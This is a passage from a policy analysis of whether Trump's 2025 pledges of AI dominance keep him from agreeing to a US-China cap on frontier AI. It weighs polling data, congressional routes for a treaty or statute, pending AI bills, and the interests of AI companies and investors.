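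He could hold both positions because "minimum" guardrails are by definition not robust, and an understanding with Xi is not a global rule. A cap on frontier AI would conflict with his stance, though, because a limit that changed what American companies could build would be worth signing only if it were robust.

### What the steps limit

None of these steps caps the development of frontier AI.

| Step | What it restricts | Limit on development |
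|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Nothing | None |
| Incident channel | Nothing | None |
| Joint Commitment by six companies | Companies promise controls and outside audits, with no stated penalty | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing so far | None |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown | None reported |
| Humans in military decisions | How armed forces use AI | None |

The military agreement comes closest to arms control, because it would forbid something that at least one country's military might otherwise do. It would restrict how models are used but leave both countries free to train any model they like.

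Bessent's defence of the Shenzhen agreement illustrates how the administration reconciles a limit with the AI race. He said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead, as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument made the agreement easy to defend, but a president could not use it for a cap on frontier AI, because the cap's purpose would be to limit the competition itself.

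### Who objected, and on what grounds

The pressure from the right came mostly before the agreements and was general. The Heritage Foundation's warning against strategic concessions applied to the whole relationship with China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" in September but said losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Kratsios belonged to the administration that had just created the dialogue, and his remarks about global governance seemed meant to reassure people who feared the dialogue would grow.

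Other critics thought Trump had done too little. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted action to slow development. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts there valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. By 20 November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) had raised concerns that new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would strain the relationship.

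Johnson, Kratsios and Sacks based their arguments on the consequences of slowing down or on hostility to international control. In the remarks described here, none of them held Trump to the January 2025 order or the AI Action Plan. These are only a few statements by allies who had little reason to accuse him of anything, so they don't show that no critic did. Journalists came closest to accusing Trump of inconsistency. Berkowitz contrasted the new dialogue with Trump's view that beating China matters most in AI, and ABC News drew a similar contrast. Both were comparing the agreements with Trump's general rhetoric about the race, and neither accused him of breaking a promise.

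Even a complete absence of domestic criticism would reveal little about audience costs, because Trump had not broken his commitment to AI dominance. He had agreed to talk, share information and keep humans in charge of weapons, and a government can do all of that while trying to win the AI race.

### Whether the pledges held Trump back

Trump refused to slow development throughout these three months. One explanation is that the 2025 pledges constrained him, because he expected supporters to punish him for abandoning the race. Another is that he never wanted to slow down, and the pledges merely reflected this.

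What the president accepted fits the first explanation. Every step stopped just short of limiting American development, as one would expect from a president protecting a promise to win. Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists behind the work on the ratification premium, told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had "professed the value of AI for global competition", which made bold joint action very difficult. She may have meant that leaders are partly constrained by their own words, but she may equally have meant the interests behind those words.

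More of the evidence favours the second explanation. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order before he made dominance official policy, so his dislike of restrictions came first. He has also kept supporting data centres while, according to Superville and Tang, politicians of both parties distance themselves from them. If he were only keeping up appearances, he would have little reason to defend an unpopular part of the AI boom in an election year.

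September 2026 was also an unusually good time for Trump to change course. The chief executives who stood to lose money from a slowdown were asking for one. The leading House Democrat was ready to support him, and the Republican Speaker was calling for safety measures. A series of incidents with AI agents had also provided new information, which was the excuse that worked best in the experiments. A president who privately wanted to slow down and feared only being called inconsistent could have said that the facts had changed and that the industry agreed, but Trump said that the fears were a hoax.

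Trump also kept adding to his commitment to AI dominance. Someone who feels trapped by a promise usually stops repeating it or begins to redefine it. In Doonbeg, Trump said that the winner was still to be decided. He could have said that America had already won, which would have prepared the way for a limit on frontier AI.

He also did not seem worried about contradicting himself on AI. In September he agreed to a dialogue on its risks, by 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on safety, and on 20 November he announced joint safety measures with China. None of these reversals concerned dominance, so they show only that he tolerates inconsistency on related subjects.

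The case that the president acted from preference is not conclusive. A president who felt constrained would have good reason to hide it, and might denounce the slowdown loudly to please the people he feared. The excuses available in September may also have seemed weaker to him than they do on paper, because he had rejected the argument from danger in 2025. And over three months, a constrained president would have left much the same public record as one who wanted to race.

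Trump may have had a third motive for publicly refusing to slow down, which was to get better terms from China. This is plausible under Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, in which a leader who appears unable to back down puts more pressure on the opponent. If so, he would be open to a cap on the right terms, and his refusal would be weak evidence of either his preferences or his fear of voters.

If Trump did not want a cap, autumn 2026 was a weaker test of the pledge than it first appears, because a promise restrains a leader only when the leader wants to do what it forbids. The pledge's strength would still be unknown. It could be a serious obstacle for a president who had made the same promise and then came to think that frontier AI was too dangerous.

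### Evidence that would tell the two explanations apart

Some of the best evidence would be private, and historians may not see it for years. The two explanations also predict different behaviour, which outsiders can already watch for.

| Evidence | If the pledges constrained Trump | If he wanted the race anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of private advice | Advisers worry about broken promises and angry supporters | Advisers worry about China catching up |
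| Restraint that few voters would notice | He accepts it | He rejects it too |
| His position once he faces no more elections | It softens | It stays the same |
| A mutual limit that preserved the American lead | He hesitates unless he can call it a victory | He may be interested |
| A successor with similar views who made no pledge | More willing to sign a cap | No more willing |

One case offers a little evidence about restraint that few voters would notice. Trump's administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one model, and he could have kept quiet about it. Instead, according to The Irish Times, he said in September that it had already stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He apparently expected credit for the restriction, not punishment. But it affected one company he had quarrelled with and did not slow the industry.

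Trump cannot run for president again, and the midterm elections of 3 November were the last national vote before the contest to replace him. If fear of voters had been holding him back from supporting robust regulation, he had more freedom after the midterms, but he still opposed it sixteen days later. His own preference explains this slightly better than fear of voters does. However, sixteen days is a short time, and he still needs Republicans in Congress and may care how his party does in 2028.

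Comparing Trump with a successor would be the most direct test, but it requires two presidents with similar views facing similar risks, and AI is changing too fast for that. An offer from Beijing would be a quicker and more revealing test. If Xi proposed a limit on the speed of AI development that left the American lead intact, Trump could no longer object that slowing down would let China win. He would have to accept or give another reason for refusing, and that reason would help show what had been stopping him. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

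## Voters, Congress and companies as possible opponents of a cap

Voters, members of Congress and AI companies could each oppose a cap, for different reasons, and politically damage a president who wanted one. Their opposition counts as an audience cost only if they would object less to the same cap from a president who had never promised dominance.

### How much voters value leading in AI

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

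| Group | Extremely or very important (%) | Somewhat (%) | Not too or not at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43 | 34 | 22 |
| Republicans and leaners | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| Democrats and leaners | 34 | 35 | 29 |
| Ages 18–29 | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Ages 65 and over | 56 | 30 | 11 |

The youngest and oldest adults differ more than the parties do in how much they care about the lead, so loyalty to Trump is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

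The public looks keener on American leadership in AI when the survey question is worded differently. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025, in which 72 percent rated the importance of that leadership at least 6 out of 10 and 37 percent rated it 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* calls this "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. But a 6 out of 10 may mean little more than "somewhat important" in Pew's survey, where the top two groups add up to a similar 77 percent.

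Voters seem to value US leadership in AI less when they weigh it against other goals. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 about the government's priorities for AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to value competition, but *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties gave priority to human control. A president defending a cap would do better to talk about human control than about competition with China.

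In Pew's survey, only 12 percent of Americans said the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent said China was ahead. The rest were unsure or said the two were even. People who think China leads would not see an equal cap on both countries as giving up an American lead. But they would also be hard to persuade that the United States had already won, and claiming victory is the easiest way for Trump to say he has kept his promise of AI dominance.

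### Slowing down while China continues

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compiles five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These results do not establish that respondents would accept the consequences of a slowdown, so several pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against the risk of losing to China.

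The earliest poll, published by TIME in June 2024, came before Trump's pledges. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar question from Fox News in December 2025. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) stated the possible loss more bluntly. The Politico Poll of September 2026, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), also asked about falling behind.

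| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A careful approach, or being first | 75% of each party chose care |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 chose care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the country might lose its lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk | Respondents split |

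Support appears to weaken as the question mentions falling behind more directly, although the pollsters used different samples and wording. Respondents can also endorse being "careful" without committing to much. The Politico result is the most discouraging for a president considering a cap, because 63 percent of the same respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many of them evidently thought that falling behind might be just as bad, or doubted that an American slowdown would reduce the danger. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the American lead.

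Pollsters find clearer majorities for limits on AI when their questions don't mention China. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 percent of 1,509 adults favoured a pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks, and 16 percent were opposed. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, found 64 percent support for an immediate pause on advanced AI. But these majorities might shrink in a real campaign, because opponents would repeatedly bring up China.

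Voter support also depends on the form of the limit. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, found that a majority preferred mandatory safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. The institute favours oversight, so its choice of options deserves some caution. Still, the finding suggests voters would accept a limit on the pace of new models more readily than an open-ended prohibition.

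### A limit that also binds China

These questions either assume that China would keep developing AI or do not mention what it would do. A cap would slow both countries. This would remove the main reason for refusing in the Politico poll but create a new one, the fear that China would cheat.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes an experiment that tested support for a trade-off similar to a cap. It asked Americans whether the United States should seek cooperation with China to reduce the risks of an AI arms race, for example through common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Respondents weakly agreed. They also weakly agreed that the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many people apparently want both to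 compete and to cooperate, so a voter who likes the dominance pledge will not necessarily dislike a cap.

Polling on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons offers a more recent comparison. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read briefings and arguments from both sides before answering. Most found the arguments against a ban convincing, including that constraints on America could give its enemies the upper hand, but 74 percent still wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was similar among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent).

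The survey began a week after Trump launched the AI Action Plan, so the promise to win the race had not turned Republican voters against a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Total support had fallen from 81 percent in 2024, but the survey cannot show whether such pledges caused the drop. Autonomous weapons are also an easier case than frontier AI, because banning them would not affect products that people use at work.

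Distrust of China is the largest obstacle. Before the 2025 pledges, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible agreements limiting AI development, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. The question did not mention inspections, so the poll does not measure whether people would trust a system for checking China's compliance. A president would have to make verification central to the public case for a cap.

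Distrust has not led Americans to reject all deals with China. In a May 2026 poll by American Compass, a conservative think tank, Americans preferred by 66 to 12 percent that Trump seek more economic cooperation with China rather than take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Even China hawks preferred cooperation, by 55 to 24 percent. American Compass defined hawks as people who consider China a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports to China. According to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), 62 percent of Americans opposed significantly reducing trade between the two countries. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found majority support for engagement, although Republicans remained focused on limiting China's rise.

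American Compass also found that most Americans are sceptical of sharing technology with China, so an agreement could easily lose public support because of its terms. A limit might become unpopular, for example, if Beijing demanded advanced chips in return for signing.

Sargent and colleagues provide some evidence on who should run a cap. They asked respondents whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", and the most popular specific options were multinational and public-private partnerships. They estimated that each extra point out of 10 a respondent gave to the importance of American leadership multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.18 (*e*<sup>0.162</sup>), and the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.26. People who want America to lead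 therefore somewhat favour the US government, but they do not reject international control as such.

### Whether the pledges changed voters' minds

Polls show little sign that the pledges made a cap less popular by persuading voters that the country must win. Large majorities preferred caution to speed in both 2024 and late 2025, and Verasight found 67 percent support for a pause in the two weeks after Trump's launch speech. Nobody appears to have asked the same people the same question throughout this period, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

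Experiments on race messages have given mixed results. In a GovAI experiment, some respondents read a short article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The article did little to change support for either investment or cooperation. A warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war had more effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. America's New Majority Project, by contrast, found that the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the leader. Neither study can reproduce the effect of a president repeating a message for years.

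Republican voters may value the U.S. lead in AI partly because Trump tells them to. If so, his pledge is less of an obstacle to him than it looks, since voters who took their view from him might also follow him if he changed it. A successor who lacked their loyalty would face the same opinions with less influence over the voters who hold them.

Most Trump voters support some regulation of AI. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, about three-quarters of them wanted strict rules or at least broad principles for companies, and only 13 percent wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. A cap goes much further than such rules or principles, so the poll doesn't show whether these voters would support one, but their support for regulation makes opposition on principle less likely.

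Many voters may not care enough about AI to punish anyone for a cap. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. A new organisation that campaigns on AI commissioned the poll and had no obvious reason to play the issue down. A cap would attract more attention than AI policy usually does, but voters who rank AI last are unlikely to desert a president because a cap conflicts with the wording of a 2025 executive order.

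Many of the voters who do care want more regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. He has little approval on the subject to lose, and some who disapprove do so because he opposes regulation.

### How a cap could pass

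Congress could stop a cap that most voters wanted. Its power depends on the legal form the president chooses.

| Route | Support needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators if all 100 vote |
| Agreement approved by statute | A majority in both chambers, and usually 60 senators to end debate | A House majority or 41 senators |
| Executive agreement alone | No vote | Nobody directly, though Congress can refuse money or pass a law against it |
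| Domestic statute without an agreement | The same as for any law | A House majority, 41 senators, or the president's veto |

The Senate majority leader or the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee can also delay a treaty, perhaps for years, by not scheduling a vote on it. Senators willing to support the treaty can attach conditions, which China might reject.

An executive agreement avoids these obstacles but is easy to undo. A majority of senators opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, but it took effect because they fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on a resolution of disapproval. Earlier that year, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. Tom Cotton, now a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, organised the letter. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Chinese negotiators know this history and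 would probably offer less for an agreement that might last only until the next election.

The president may need Congress to approve a cap. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or a law for agreements that limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. An AI model is not obviously an armament, but the administration has spent two years describing AI dominance as a matter of national security, and opponents could quote those statements to demand a vote. The 2025 language could therefore make a cap harder to adopt even if no voter remembered it.

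A president would also need power over American companies. An executive agreement with another government gives officials little authority by itself to stop a company from training a model. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, but it is a doubtful basis for a prohibition. Voluntary compliance might be enough for a while if the leading developers accepted the limit, but one company that refused and sued could show how little authority the government had to enforce it. A durable version of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research and chips as well as training, would almost certainly need a statute.

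### The bills of late 2026 and the China argument

Members of Congress have begun to write bills that could grant this power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals, none of which Congress had passed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
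- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap because it includes a power to limit growth in capabilities, which a president could use to carry out an agreement with China. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Schiff's approval requirement would be a weaker limit, since a company could still train an unapproved model and use it internally.

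A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is much stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason (November 2026) objected that the bill was too broad in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

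Opponents of federal regulation often argue that it would give China the lead in AI. Change Research names Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who make this argument. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a June 2026 Politico article, describes lawmakers' fears that too much regulation would let China catch up and that too little would let AI wreak havoc.

The argument is strongest against a purely domestic law, because such a law would restrict American developers but not Chinese ones. Opponents would have to change the argument to use it against a mutual cap. They could say that China would cheat, that inspectors would learn American secrets, or that equal limits favour the country that is behind. Each of these is a claim about consequences that doesn't depend on what Trump promised in 2025, and a president could answer it by negotiating better terms.

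Trump did not originate the argument that regulation would help China. Technology executives and lobbyists were already making it to politicians when TIME published its poll in June 2024. Trump gave Republicans a reason to repeat it and the language to do so, but a president without his record would have met much the same resistance.

Opponents of a cap will probably quote the pledge even if it isn't why they oppose the cap. A senator who had always opposed limits on AI would still use the July 2025 speech in an advertisement if it helped. That would look like an audience cost, but it would be one only if the advertisement turned people against the cap who would otherwise have accepted it, so counting how often critics mention broken promises would overstate the effect.

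Trump might face fewer accusations of surrender over a cap than another president would. Republicans mostly blamed Nvidia and the Commerce Department for the chip sales, and few would want to accuse their own party's leader. Democrats could do so more freely, but they would have less reason to because many of them want AI to slow down. They might criticize the cap's terms, or Trump for waiting so long.

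### What companies and investors stand to lose

Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). OpenAI's purchase commitments were smaller, at $665 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed over $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI.

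If a strict cap reduced sales, the companies would still owe this money, and their lenders and shareholders would share the loss. Like the Stargate sites, these obligations give them a reason to oppose a cap from any president.

Yet some of the most exposed companies have asked for limits. Amodei, whose company has the $895 billion of commitments, called for a slower pace in September, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Finke notes that Amodei and Hassabis had already favoured slower development at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

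One explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. Another is that each company wants to slow down only if its competitors must too, which a cap would require. The companies' commitments would also probably be easier to meet under a speed limit than under a ban. Amodei's November plan would have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Customers could keep paying for existing models in the meantime, so the developer could probably pay its bills. The same executives might fight a low ceiling on training, because it could keep their products from improving for years.

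Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge has some merit, because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor cannot, and a limit on progress protects whoever is already ahead. But the plan would also let the government block the leading companies' own training runs, which would be odd for them to want if their only aim were profit. Applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing power would address much of the complaint by exempting most small companies.

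Sacks signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, so he may feel bound by its promise to win. But his charge of regulatory capture is about who gains from the rules, and he could have made it against any president's plan. Vance made a similar point in Paris before the Action Plan existed.

### Political money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

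Alex Bores, a New York politician who wrote a state AI safety law, became a leading target of the industry when he ran for Congress, and lost. Gold reports that he later launched the organisation that commissioned the September poll. His defeat alone does not show that industry money decided the race, but it could still make legislators cautious. A senator with no firm view on AI might avoid a vote that could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

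Both camps are spending money, so the industry would not be united against a cap. A president could look to Anthropic and its allies to spend money defending supporters of a moderate limit, though that spending would draw Sacks's charge. The balance between the camps would change if the limit were strict enough to threaten Anthropic's revenue too.

### Which objections come from the pledge

The test is whether the objector would say the same thing to a president who had never promised dominance.

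| Objection to a cap | Who is likely to make it | Would a president without the pledge face it? | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will cheat or overtake us | Voters, Republicans in Congress | Yes | Policy cost |
| We will lose sales, rent or the value of our shares | Companies, investors, landlords | Yes | Policy cost |
| The rules protect the largest developers | Sacks, smaller companies | Yes | Policy cost |
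| International inspectors will control American technology | Administration officials, some senators | Yes | Policy cost |
| America has to win the race | Republican voters and legislators | Yes, though perhaps less often | Policy cost, possibly increased by the pledge |
| We invested because the president promised to win | Companies, investors | No | Audience cost |
| The president promised to win and gave up | Disappointed supporters, political rivals | No | Audience cost |

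Investors could complain that they had relied on the promise, but this would be hard to prove. They had planned large data centres before Trump took office, and expected demand explains most of their later spending. The charge of giving up is more plausible, especially in a Republican primary, where a rival could use it against Vance or anyone else in the administration who had supported the cap.

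The effect of such a charge would depend on whether the agreement was a treaty or an executive agreement. If 32 senators already opposed a treaty because they distrusted China, two more who opposed it over the broken promise would be enough to defeat it, even if the promise barely affected national opinion. Those two senators could object to an executive agreement but could not block it.
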